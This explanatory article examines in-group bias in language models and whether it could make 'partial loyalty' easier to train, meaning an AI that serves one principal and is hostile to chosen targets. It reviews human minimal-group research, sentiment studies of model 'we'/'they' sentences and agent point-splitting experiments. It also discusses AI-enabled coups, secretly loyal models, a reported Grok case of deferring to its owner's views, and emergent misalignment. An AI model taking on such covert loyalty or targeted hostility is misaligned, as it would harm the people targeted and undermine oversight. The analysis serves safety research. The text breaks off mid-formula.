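# In-group bias in language models and whether it makes partial loyalty easier to train

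## What are in-group bias and partial loyalty, and why might they be connected?

In-group bias is the tendency to favor one's own group over others, both in judging people and in dealing with them. Social psychologists have studied it in humans for more than half a century. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from human writing. Researchers have found a similar bias in what many of these models write about "us" and "them" and in how some agents divide points.

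Partial loyalty is a disposition that someone might try to train into an AI, which would then serve one person or organization (its principal) faithfully and be hostile or ruthless toward chosen targets. In-group bias might make this easier to train. If a model already tends to side with "us" against "them", then perhaps much of the training is already done, and the trainer need only specify who "we" and "they" are. Whether this is plausible depends largely on what in-group bias consists of, which psychologists were debating long before language models existed.

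### The minimal group experiments

Realistic conflict theory, an influential explanation of hostility between groups pioneered by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, holds that groups turn against each other when they compete for the same scarce things. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wondered whether people would favor their own group without such conflict. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, recounts that Tajfel's team planned to start with groups that had as little meaning as possible and then add features until favoritism appeared, but it appeared with the first, most minimal groups.

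In the 1971 experiments, researchers asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each subject privately which group their answers had put them in. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the sorting was actually random. Each subject then worked through a booklet of payoff tables, dividing money between two other people identified only by code number and group, such as member 51 of group X and member 33 of group Y. Subjects never awarded money to themselves, so favoring their own group earned them nothing.

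Many of the choices were fair, but the subjects also reliably favored their own group, and the tables let the researchers see what kind of favoritism it was. In Otten's example, one option awards 12 points to the in-group member and 11 to the out-group member, and another awards 11 and 9. Anyone who wants the most points for their own group picks the first option. The only reason to pick the second is to be further ahead, since it gives the in-group one point less but widens the gap from one point to two. According to Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, the gap mattered more to subjects than the in-group's profit did. Otten finds that it mattered more only in some instances.

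The favoritism persisted when Tajfel and a colleague told subjects that the sorting was random, so it did not depend on subjects thinking that their group shared their taste in painting. An objection that is harder to answer is that subjects could tell from all the talk of groups what the experimenters hoped to see. Tajfel and Turner replied that few subjects had guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always conform to it. They added that even if a hint was enough, it would still need explaining why a hint so easily sets off competition rather than fair division. The objection probably has more force against experiments on language models, since developers train most of them to work out what response a prompt calls for and supply it.

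### Why an empty label might matter

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory to explain these results. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves. Part of a person's self-image, their social identity, comes from the groups they belong to, and people judge a group by comparing it with other groups. So they try to make their own group come out ahead on whatever measure is available, which in the experiments was only money. The theory predicts this only when a person sees the group as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison, and the other group is worth comparing with.

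Some research suggests that part of what looks like group feeling is a preference for people who resemble oneself. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) summarizes seven experiments that Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey ran on more than 1,400 people in the United Kingdom, without sorting them into groups. Each participant learned one thing about one other person: which painting that person preferred, how many dots they had estimated, or how their coin had landed. Participants gave 43.1 percent more money, on average, to someone whose answer or coin flip matched their own. Group labels may still have an effect of their own, since Tajfel's team had found that openly sorting people into groups at random influenced them more than personal similarity did.

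The basic effect seems solid. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied. It is harder to say what carries over to a language model. A model has no obvious self-esteem to protect, so if it favors a group with an arbitrary name, it more likely learned the pattern from people who do the same.

### Favoritism without hostility

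Brewer (1999) argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* that people often prefer their own group without hating outsiders, whom they may regard with indifference, sympathy or even admiration. The sociologist William Graham Sumner had written in 1906 that loyalty to the group and "hatred and contempt for outsiders" grow together. If Brewer is right, Tajfel's results don't prove that people dislike outsiders.

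Some of Brewer's evidence comes from a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of them rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. Yet the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. Brewer also drew on minimal group experiments in which subjects divided unpleasant outcomes instead of rewards. The favoritism seen with rewards nearly vanished, as though people were willing to give their own group more but reluctant to hurt the other.

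The laboratory evidence for this case is weaker than the East African evidence. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues reviewed four decades of experiments and report that only a few studies confirm the difference between rewards and penalties, while others find none. In-group love alone also has trouble explaining the subject who picks 11 and 9 over 12 and 11, since that choice gives up one point to leave the other side two points worse off. Still, holding back a reward is milder than inflicting a loss, and the East African result does not depend on payoff tables.

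Favoritism can still harm outsiders. Brewer notes that they get less help in ambiguous situations and less benefit of the doubt, and *With malice toward none* (2014) argues that helping an advantaged group can produce unequal treatment at least as readily as harming a disadvantaged one. Brewer also describes conditions under which favoritism can turn into hostility, including a belief that the group's moral rules are absolute, a sense that outsiders threaten the group, and leaders who stir up fear of outsiders to gain or keep power. A trainer could write several of these conditions into a prompt or training examples, for instance by describing the target as a danger to the principal.

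The conjecture about AI depends heavily on which of the two was right. If Sumner was, strengthening an AI's attachment to its principal should also produce some hostility to outsiders, whereas if Brewer was, the trainer has to supply the hostility separately. Even if Brewer was right about people, a model might not inherit the pattern, because it learns from what people write, and they may well write more about their enemies than about neighbors they are indifferent to.

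### How a model acquires a disposition

Developers first train a language model to predict text across a vast body of human writing. The result is a base model, which continues any passage in the style of that writing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, explains that the model picks up bias and deception along with useful skills because the writing covers the full range of human behavior. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning.

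A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It steers the answer without changing the model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model for every later conversation. Either can give the model a persona, meaning a character or identity that it takes on. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt telling ChatGPT that it was a person who placed extreme importance on individualism. That one sentence gave the model an in-group of people with individualist values and, by implication, an out-group of people with collectivist values.

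Fine-tuning can also change a model far more than the trainer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example begins to behave harmfully in a broad range of situations. In the original case, reported by Quanta Magazine (2025), the examples contained only insecure code, yet the model began suggesting that AI should enslave humans.

### What partial loyalty would look like

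*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes a scenario in which a country's military buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. These robots have a principal but no particular enemies. They would be partially loyal if the head of state also had them trained to treat members of one opposition party as enemies while still behaving decently toward everybody else.

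Partial loyalty differs from secret loyalty in that it can be secret or open. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a principal's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, describes several forms that loyalty to a principal might take. The AI might promote the principal's interests at other people's expense, work harder or drop its usual constraints when it believes a task comes from the principal, or think too highly of the principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a case from a deployed system. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called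 the behavior unintended. These examples all concern how the AI treats or views its principal. Hostility to a target is an additional element, which the Grok case did not involve.

Forethought's argument explains why the combination is worrying. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace them with systems loyal only to that leader, removing a check that has always kept power spread among more people. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this loyal by default, and the argument concerns AI much more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Human soldiers are presumably most likely to refuse when ordered to attack their compatriots. A leader planning a coup would want an AI that obeys that order without hesitation and stays safe for the leader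 to be around.

Building a model with such a loyalty may be hard. The LessWrong post points out that anyone who tries must instill one specific goal in the model and be confident that it worked, which amounts to solving a version of the alignment problem. If training on human text has already given the model a suitable structure, the task is easier than it looks.

### Three claims in one

The conjecture bundles together three claims, any of which could fail.

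The hypothesis that in-group bias makes partial loyalty easier to train first assumes that models have learned an "us versus them" structure. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of sentences that models write about "we" and "they", concluded that most of the models it tested had. Evidence from behavior would be stronger, such as agents giving more to their own group even when the groups are as meaningless as Tajfel's. The assumption would be weakened if the bias disappeared whenever a researcher reworded the prompt, or appeared only when the prompt suggested it. Brewer's distinction also applies here. A model that rewards its own group but won't penalize the other has learned favoritism, and a trainer who wants hostility would still have to get it from another source.

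Even if the structure exists, it may not make hostility toward a chosen target easier to instil. Training a model to be hostile to some group is only weak evidence that it does, because fine-tuning can instil all sorts of behavior. Researchers could instead train two copies of a model on the same number of hostile examples, presenting the target to one copy as a rival of the model's own group and to the other with no mention of groups. If the group framing produced stronger hostility, or the same hostility from fewer examples, that would be evidence that the structure makes hostility easier to instil, and no difference would be evidence against it. Researchers could also compare a strongly biased model with a version that has had the bias trained out.

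Another claim is that the structure keeps the hostility on its target. Testing this requires checking how the trained model treats other groups and its own principal, and how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Decent behavior in all three cases would support the claim, particularly if a model trained without the group framing behaved worse. Harm that spread to any of them would count against it, and emergent misalignment is a reason to expect some spread. The human evidence that Brewer cites is mixed. Among Black South Africans in one study, stronger identification with the in-group went with more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners but not toward English-speaking whites. In American surveys, however, many white respondents' attitudes toward Asian and Hispanic immigrants were largely an extension of the attitudes they already held toward African Americans.

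If partial loyalty is easier to train, it may also be harder to confine to the intended target. If a model's concept of an out-group is general enough for a trainer to apply it to any target, hostility toward one out-group could easily spread to others.

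## Do language models write more kindly about "us" than about "them"?

Most of the language models tested so far write more kindly about "us" than about "them". Base models tend to continue "We are" more positively than "They are". The difference is moderate, about the same size as in ordinary web writing, and it is much less clear that it amounts to taking sides. Most of the evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose paper, as published in 2024, covers 77 models.

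### From two words to an odds ratio

Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each model. A base model only needs those two words as a prompt. They threw out sentences shorter than ten characters or five words, along with sentences that shared a run of five words, and kept generating until they had enough. They usually discarded between 40 and 70 percent of the raw output.

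Chat models can't usually do this. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have got cut off. A plain request to finish the sentence didn't help much either, because the answers were very repetitive. Half of the ten samples in the preprint are about being ready for a challenge. So for these models the researchers supplied a random sentence from the web as context and then asked for a sentence with the right opening. Fifty-six models, most of them base models, could work with the bare two words, and the headline results concern those 56. (An earlier preprint gave 56 as the size of the whole study.)

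A separate model, built to recognize sentiment in tweets, then labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Ten other ways of scoring the sentences gave broadly similar results. Finally, Hu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome:

log odds of a positive sentence = α + β₁ × (begins with "We") + β₂ × (variety of words) + β₃ × (length)

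The variety and length terms are controls, since a model that rambles or repeats itself might get different sentiment labels for reasons unrelated to groups. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is 1 if "we" and "they" sentences are equally likely to be positive and more than 1 if "we" sentences are more likely to be. Hu and colleagues call this ingroup solidarity. They ran the same regression for negative sentences, with "They" in place of "We", and call that result outgroup hostility.

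Of the 56 models, 52 showed statistically significant solidarity and 50 showed statistically significant hostility. The researchers used a strict significance threshold because they ran 112 tests. Across all the models together, the odds ratio was 1.93 for positive sentences and 2.15 for negative ones.

The paper says "we" sentences are 93 percent more likely to be positive, which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's "they" sentences are positive. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of about 0.83 for "we" sentences, or a probability of 0.83 / 1.83, about 45 percent. "We" sentences would then be positive about one and a half times as often as "they" sentences. Reading the 93 percent as an increase in probability would give 58 percent instead of 45.

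Similarly, if 10 percent of "we" sentences are negative, an odds ratio of 2.15 means that about 19 percent of "they" sentences are. These starting percentages are fairly realistic. The coefficients in Hu and colleagues' preprint imply that, for a typical model, roughly 32 percent of "they" sentences are positive and 11 percent of "we" sentences are negative. On those numbers, almost four in five "they" sentences are neutral or positive.

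Some models have much higher odds ratios for hostility, such as 7.90 for LLaMA-13B and 8.42 for Gemma-7B. But an odds ratio can also be large because the smaller of the two rates is tiny. The uncertainty around LLaMA-13B's figure is roughly what we would expect if about 2 percent of its "we" sentences and 14 percent of its "they" sentences were negative. If so, LLaMA-13B wrote negative sentences about "them" no more often than a typical model, and its odds ratio was high because it hardly ever wrote negative sentences about "us".

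### The same gap in human writing and real chats

For a human baseline, Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text that developers use for training, and put them through the same steps. They also studied real use in two public collections of conversations. WildChat has over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models. The table below shows their odds ratios as percentages, using the same starting points as above.

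| Who wrote the sentences | Odds ratio, positive | Positive "we" sentences, if 30% of "they" sentences are positive | Odds ratio, negative | Negative "they" sentences, if 10% of "we" sentences are negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models, bare prompt | 1.93 | 45% | 2.15 | 19% |
| People, on the web | 1.68 | 42% | 1.70 | 16% |
| Chatbots, in real conversations | 1.80 | 44% | 1.57 | 15% |
| Users, in the same conversations | 1.86 | 44% | 2.58 | 22% |

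Hu and colleagues found no significant difference from the human average in 44 models for solidarity and in 42 for hostility. This does not establish that the models match people, because with 2,000 sentences per model, each odds ratio is uncertain by about 20 percent in either direction. The human texts also vary widely. In the preprint, of the text collections compared, The Pile had the largest gap in positive sentences (1.97) and the smallest in negative ones (1.43), while C4 had a gap of 2.21 in negative sentences. Still, the resemblance is what one would expect if models learned the gap from their training text, and the gap widened when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on partisan tweets.

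Many of the web's "we are" sentences presumably come from companies, charities and clubs describing themselves. One of the sample sentences, from a version of GPT-2, is about "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level". A model that writes this way may have learned how "About us" pages sound without learning anything about loyalty.

Hu and colleagues checked part of this in their preprint by using a computer to sort the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics. They found that "we" and "they" sentences tended to be about different things. Once they controlled for topic, 44 of the 51 models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility. So subject matter explains some of the gap (LLaMA-13B's hostility figure fell from 7.90 to 5.23) but not most of it. However, topic only roughly indicates the kind of document a sentence belongs to, since a brochure and a complaint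 can be about the same business.

The real conversations matter because they don't depend on an artificial prompt. Hu and colleagues extracted about 20,800 sentences by models and 4,600 by users from the two collections. The models wrote more kindly about "us" here too, although nearly all of them had been trained as chatbots. The ChatGPT result is a little surprising, because GPT-4 showed essentially no gap when the researchers tested it with the random-context prompt (odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.00). In WildChat, where the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the ratios were 1.71 and 1.40.

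Hu and colleagues suggest that users' own biased messages may have influenced the replies, or that safety training becomes less effective over a long conversation. Another possibility is that users ask chatbots for cover letters, advertisements and speeches, where "we" sentences are cheerful whoever writes them. The sentence counts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Chinese models, two kinds of "they", and 240 groups

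Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Mandarin in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, which helps because English web pages might be peculiar in some way. They collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models, five base and five instruction-tuned. Besides "we are" and "they are", they used openings such as "we usually" and "they believe". Three automatic classifiers labeled each response's sentiment by vote. When the researchers labeled 200 sentences by hand, their labels matched the vote 83.5 percent of the time.

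The gap appeared again in nearly every model, but it was often very small, with many odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30 percent of "they" sentences are positive, a ratio of 1.2 means 34 percent of "we" sentences are, a difference few readers would notice. The base models had larger gaps, mostly because they wrote more negatively about "them", not because they wrote more positively about "us".

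Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity, using a tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity is closer to hostility than negative sentiment is, since a sentence can be gloomy without being insulting. "They" sentences scored higher than "we" sentences in nearly all the models, but the gap was small, typically 0.01 to 0.04. Instruction tuning often shrank the sentiment gap but had less effect on the toxicity gap.

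Written Mandarin has two words for "they" that sound the same. One is only for women, and the other is the default for men, mixed groups or people of unspecified gender. In several models, prompts with the feminine form produced more toxic sentences than prompts with the default, especially in base models. At least part of what looks like bias against "them" in those models is therefore about women.

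The results for the 240 social groups show the same pattern. The prompts took the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are", where X was a group such as Shanghainese, Buddhists or doctoral graduates. Both versions name the same group, so any difference between them comes from whether the sentence is written from a member's or an observer's point of view. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the odds ratios typically exceeded 1.4 for groups defined by gender, race or nationality. For ethnicity and level of education, they were close to 1 or below it. For sexual orientation, "we" sentences scored worse on toxicity than "they" sentences.

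That unevenness is some evidence against the idea that models have a general rule of favoring "us", which would apply about equally to any group. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have reduced the bias more in some categories than in others. That's possible, but Qwen3-8B-Base is a base model, so it should have had little safety training. It seems more likely that the model is reproducing how people write about each group, which varies.

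Some evidence does suggest a general rule. Hu and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on the smallest GPT-2 with women, men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students, and got odds ratios in line with those for an unnamed "we" and "they". But that is only five groups and one very small model, compared with 240 groups on the other side. Someone who wants to aim a model at a chosen target could use a general rule for any target, whereas a collection of separate habits would help with only some.

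Liu and colleagues also analyzed 4,079 sentences from Chinese conversations in WildChat. The chatbots' odds ratios were about twice those of the users, which were close to 1, whereas in the English analysis the users were at least as biased as the models. If the Chinese result is right, users' "we" and "they" sentences can't fully explain why chatbots write this way. But only 493 of the sentences came from users, and Liu and colleagues treat the Chinese analysis as exploratory.

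### Is a kinder sentence about "us" a sign of taking sides?

A gap in sentiment isn't closely comparable to Tajfel's results, because his subjects knew which group they were in and which group they were deciding about, whereas "They are" doesn't specify a group. It can introduce a rival, but just as easily the speaker's customers, children or favorite band. Hu and colleagues quote one sentence, from the model Cerebras-GPT, that calls "them" the true friends of all people, and another, from OPT-IML-30B, that calls "them", in cruder words, a bunch of idiots. Both sentences count toward the same average, although only the second is plausibly about an out-group in the psychologists' sense.

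The pronoun "we" alone also doesn't make the model part of a group. When a base model continues "We are", it writes whatever might follow those words in a document, and the "we" could be a law firm in one sentence and a protest movement in the next. Nothing connects these speakers to each other or to the model, so the completions show at most that models know how people talk about their own side. Someone who trains an AI to be loyal needs "us" to mean one particular principal every time.

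Sentiment is also a poor guide to intent. In one sample sentence, "we" politely apologize for the inconvenience but say we are unable to change the terms. The classifier labeled it negative, so it counted against the in-group, even though a loyal employee might well write it. A sentence saying that "they" are starving would presumably count as hostile, when it may express sympathy. And because the measure compares "they" with "we", a model that is fair about outsiders but reluctant to criticize its own side could still show outgroup hostility. Brewer draws a similar distinction between preferring one's own group and wishing harm to another, and the sentence test can't show which of these a model has learned.

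Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is simplified and that nobody should use it to judge individual sentences. Averaging over 1,000 sentences of each kind cancels out many of its errors, provided that they are equally common after "we" and "they". Misread apologies probably do not cancel out, because people apologize for themselves far more often than for others, but this error would make the gap look smaller than it is.

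The wording of the prompt also affects the gap, but most changes don't remove it. Hu and colleagues got similar results with other openings, such as "We often" and "They often". In the preprint, they also placed the opening after a snippet of conversation between a person and an AI assistant. In that setting, every base model they tried was more negative about "them", and some became less warm about "us". Hu and colleagues think the conversations may have contained negative remarks about other people. Since a few lines of context can change the trait this much, it looks more like a habit of style than a fixed allegiance. Only experiments on behavior can show whether a model would give "them" less when it had something to hand out.

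### Which findings hold for newer models?

Many of the models in Hu and colleagues' study were already old when it came out (the smallest GPT-2 dates from 2019), and none is close to what people use at the end of 2026. Larger models in the study showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility, so there is no strong trend to extrapolate to newer models.

Studies of somewhat newer models have also found the basic gap. The Chinese study covered Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5, among others. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, who had already reported such a gap in 2025, tested two versions of GPT-2 along with Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026). They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the pronoun, had each model write 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored the result with a list that rates words by how happy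 they sound. All four models scored higher on the "we" prompts. In three of them, including Llama-3, the difference was around 0.06, less than half the ordinary spread between continuations.

Prama and colleagues then looked for the gap inside the networks. Their method estimates, for each internal connection, how much the sentiment would change if that connection carried the signal from an altered prompt instead of the original. They ranked the connections separately for "we" prompts and "they" prompts and compared the top 300 of each. The two lists shared 76 percent of their connections in the smallest model but only 33 percent in Llama-3, which is still hundreds of times more than chance would produce. If this is right, warmth about "us" and coldness about "them" are partly separate in a model, much as Brewer argued that they are in people.

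The finding needs some caution because the altered prompts for this comparison replaced the named identity with a meaningless placeholder but kept the pronoun. The method therefore identifies connections through which the identity affects sentiment, which may not be the ones that respond to "we" or "they".

Prama and colleagues also disrupted the most important 1 percent of connections. This reduced the bias score by 3 to 36 percent, depending on the model, which was more than disrupting random connections did, but it also badly damaged the models' general language ability. These models don't appear to contain a separate us-versus-them mechanism that a trainer could direct at someone. But overwriting the signals on individual connections is a blunt method, and a gentler one, such as further training, might better separate the bias from general language ability. Prama and colleagues also say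 that a difference in outputs does not mean that a model has a social identity.

For more recent commercial models, the evidence is indirect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested how strongly seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, associate words with names in stereotypical ways. Straattaal is a street variety of Dutch that developed among young people of different ethnic backgrounds. In some versions of the test, the instructions assigned the model to a group. Bias was lowest when the instructions placed the model in the in-group, higher when they didn't mention membership, and highest when they placed it in the out-group. The larger and newer models showed the strongest bias overall.

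This at least shows that a recent model's judgments can depend on the group that a prompt places it in, which is closer to what a trainer would need than an effect of the word "we" alone. But the test measured stereotypes, not warmth or hostility, and a capable model that learns it is an outsider may only be acting out that role. None of these newer studies repeats the comparison with human web text, and the evidence from real conversations still comes from ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 and early 2024.

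## Do models act on group labels, and what drives it?

Many models act on group labels. Agents built on them usually give more points or favors to members of their own group than to outsiders, even when the groups have meaningless names. But when an agent has to give up something to be generous, a label alone has only a modest effect. Most of the favoritism then depends on how the agent has seen the two groups behave, and researchers can reverse it by changing that history.

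Experiments on behavior avoid one weakness of the sentence studies, which is that nothing connected "we" to the model. In these experiments, the prompt tells an agent which group it belongs to, and the agent decides who gets what.

### Favoritism when it is free

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, closely replicated Tajfel's experiment with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent picked one of 13 columns in a payoff table, which set how many points two other agents received. Columns nearer one end gave more to one recipient, and columns nearer the other end gave more to the other. When both recipients came from the same group, agents chose columns near the middle. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, they moved toward the columns that favored the insider. This happened with three kinds of table, which differed in how much the outsider lost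 for each point the insider gained. The shift disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human.

Wang and colleagues describe this as both favoritism toward the in-group and derogation of the out-group. Unlike Tajfel's tables, theirs can't separate the two, because the insider gains only when the outsider loses.

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, let agents interact for longer. Each simulation had 20 agents, half labeled Kappa and half Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, respond neutrally, criticize it, or gossip about a third agent. Lee tested six fairly small instruction-tuned models, running each 20 times in every condition.

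All six models Lee tested showed bias when the other agent's group label was visible, and none did when it was hidden. The models typically gave insiders more compliments or cooperation and outsiders more neutral responses, with gaps of about 6 percentage points in the least biased model, OLMo, and up to 30 in the most biased, Qwen3. Rationing cooperation and alliance offers did not significantly increase bias in any model, although realistic conflict theory predicts that it would. Under rationing, the gaps were 5 to 16 points in five models, which is the range given in Lee's abstract, and less than 1 point in OLMo.

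In one example of the bias, a Qwen3 agent in the Kappa group, described as "diplomatic and fair", greeted a Tilon agent neutrally. On the next turn, it complimented a Kappa agent that it trusted exactly as much. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any of the six models when the labels became visible. The total numbers of compliments and criticisms alone would have shown little sign of discrimination.

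Some agents did imagine a rivalry, however. Lee had each agent write a one-sentence private reason for its choice, and one Qwen3 agent explained a neutral response by saying that it and the other agent came from "rival groups", though the prompt had mentioned no rivalry. This suggests that a label alone can lead a model to draw on a story about groups that is common in its training text.

### When giving costs the giver

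Like Tajfel's schoolboys, an agent in these experiments usually gave up nothing of its own by favoring an insider. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether that matters using fifteen OpenAI models and about 4,400 small societies of agents, then repeated the most important tests on three Claude models.

A typical society had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that none could carry a meaning. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent also kept a log of what it gave and received, with everyone's group marked. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions, with no memory of the previous ones. Chen varied whether the prompt for each decision included the log and whether it showed the candidates' groups.

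Favoritism here means the points that the insider gets minus the points that the outsider gets. Chen splits it into two parts by comparing decisions that differ in only one respect:

cue effect = favoritism with labels but no history − favoritism with neither

history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels but no history

Chen measured both effects in two versions of the task. In the costless version, the agent had to give away all ten points, and the prompt stated that it would receive nothing either way. In the stake version, it could also keep points for itself, so every point it gave was a point it lost. GPT-4.1-mini gave these results:

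| Version | Cue effect | History effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costless | 6.23 | 0.42 | 6.65 |
| Stake | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.61 |

The total effect is fairly similar in the two versions, but its source differs. When the giver loses nothing by giving, the label accounts for nearly all of the effect, and ten rounds of shared history add an amount that Chen could not distinguish from zero. When the giver does lose something, history has about twice as much effect as the label.

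Suppose the agent treats both candidates alike when it sees neither labels nor history. In the costless version, a gap of 6.23 means the insider gets about 8.1 points and the outsider about 1.9. In the stake version, agents without a history keep several points for themselves. If GPT-4.1-mini keeps four, as agents did in a follow-up test, the insider gets about 3.9 and the outsider about 2.1.

Part of the fall from 6.23 to 1.84 therefore occurs because the agent gives away fewer points, since an agent that gives away only six can't produce a gap of more than six. As a share of the points given away, the gap falls from 62 percent to about 31 percent, which is still a large drop but a smaller one than in the raw numbers.

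The history effect needs the same correction, because agents with a history are more generous. With a history, all but two of the OpenAI models kept less than three points. Given its gap of 5.61, GPT-4.1-mini would be giving the insider between 6.4 and 7.8 points and the outsider between 0.8 and 2.2. The gap is 56 to 78 percent of what it gives away, so history increases favoritism even after allowing for the extra generosity. But most of the change comes from giving the insider more, and the outsider gets about as much as before or somewhat less.

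The other models mostly followed the same pattern. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a cue effect near or above 3 points when they couldn't keep points, and their median fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. With the option to keep points, the history effect was positive in 13 models, and in 11 of them it was roughly 3.5 to 8 points. In GPT-5.6-terra, the two effects add up to the maximum of 10 points. After ten rounds, it gave essentially everything to the insider and kept nothing. The points are worth nothing outside the game, but models with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of them, so they acted as though the points had value.

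To find out why group labels have such a strong effect when agents can't keep any points themselves, Chen changed the prompt for that condition one phrase at a time. With the original wording, agents gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half of their decisions. Removing only the sentence telling agents they would receive nothing cut this to 25 percent, although that sentence has no bearing on which candidate deserves more. When agents could keep points, they never made all-or-nothing splits. Chen concludes that asking a model to divide points between two groups, with nothing at stake for itself, encourages it to act out its membership. Critics of Tajfel's experiments similarly objected that subjects could tell what the experimenters hoped to see, and here there is direct evidence for that objection.

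### Strangers and aliases

A history with a few individuals can also affect how agents treat strangers. Chen added a line to the log saying that two new agents, one from each group, had joined and not interacted with anyone. When there was a stake, GPT-4.1-mini's history raised its favoritism between these newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between agents it knew. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models carried over some favoritism to the newcomers.

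The transfer matters for partial loyalty because a principal may have many allies and a target many members, and a trainer would want the AI to treat someone new from either group like those in the examples. Chen's agents do something similar with little exposure. Both the history effect and its transfer to strangers grew as Chen lengthened the history from zero to 20 rounds, and GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-terra came close to their maximum after two rounds.

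Agents with a history also favored insiders when the prompt for the final decision hid the groups. But the log still listed A3, for instance, as a member of the Blue group, so the agents may have remembered the labels rather than formed a lasting attachment that no longer needed them.

Chen gave the same two candidates new random names and left the log unchanged. With the groups hidden, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The new names made almost no difference in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models when the groups were visible. So an agent needs either a familiar name or a group label to connect a candidate to what it has seen.

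### Rewriting the history

These results show that an agent's history matters, but they don't show why. The agent might become attached to its group over ten rounds, or it might just copy the agents around it. Live play can't separate these explanations, because agents that favor insiders also play alongside others that do.

Chen therefore replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In one script, each group favored itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, each group generally favored itself, but the insider whom the agent had to judge had always been stingy toward the agent, and the outsider had always been generous. The table shows favoritism when the agent had a stake and the groups were hidden in the final decision. Negative numbers mean the agent favored the outsider.

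| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
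| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

In all eighteen models, favoritism nearly vanished when the agent had seen only even splits, and it reversed when the agent had seen its own group favor the other group.

A simple formula makes the comparison clearer:

favoritism = d + c × n

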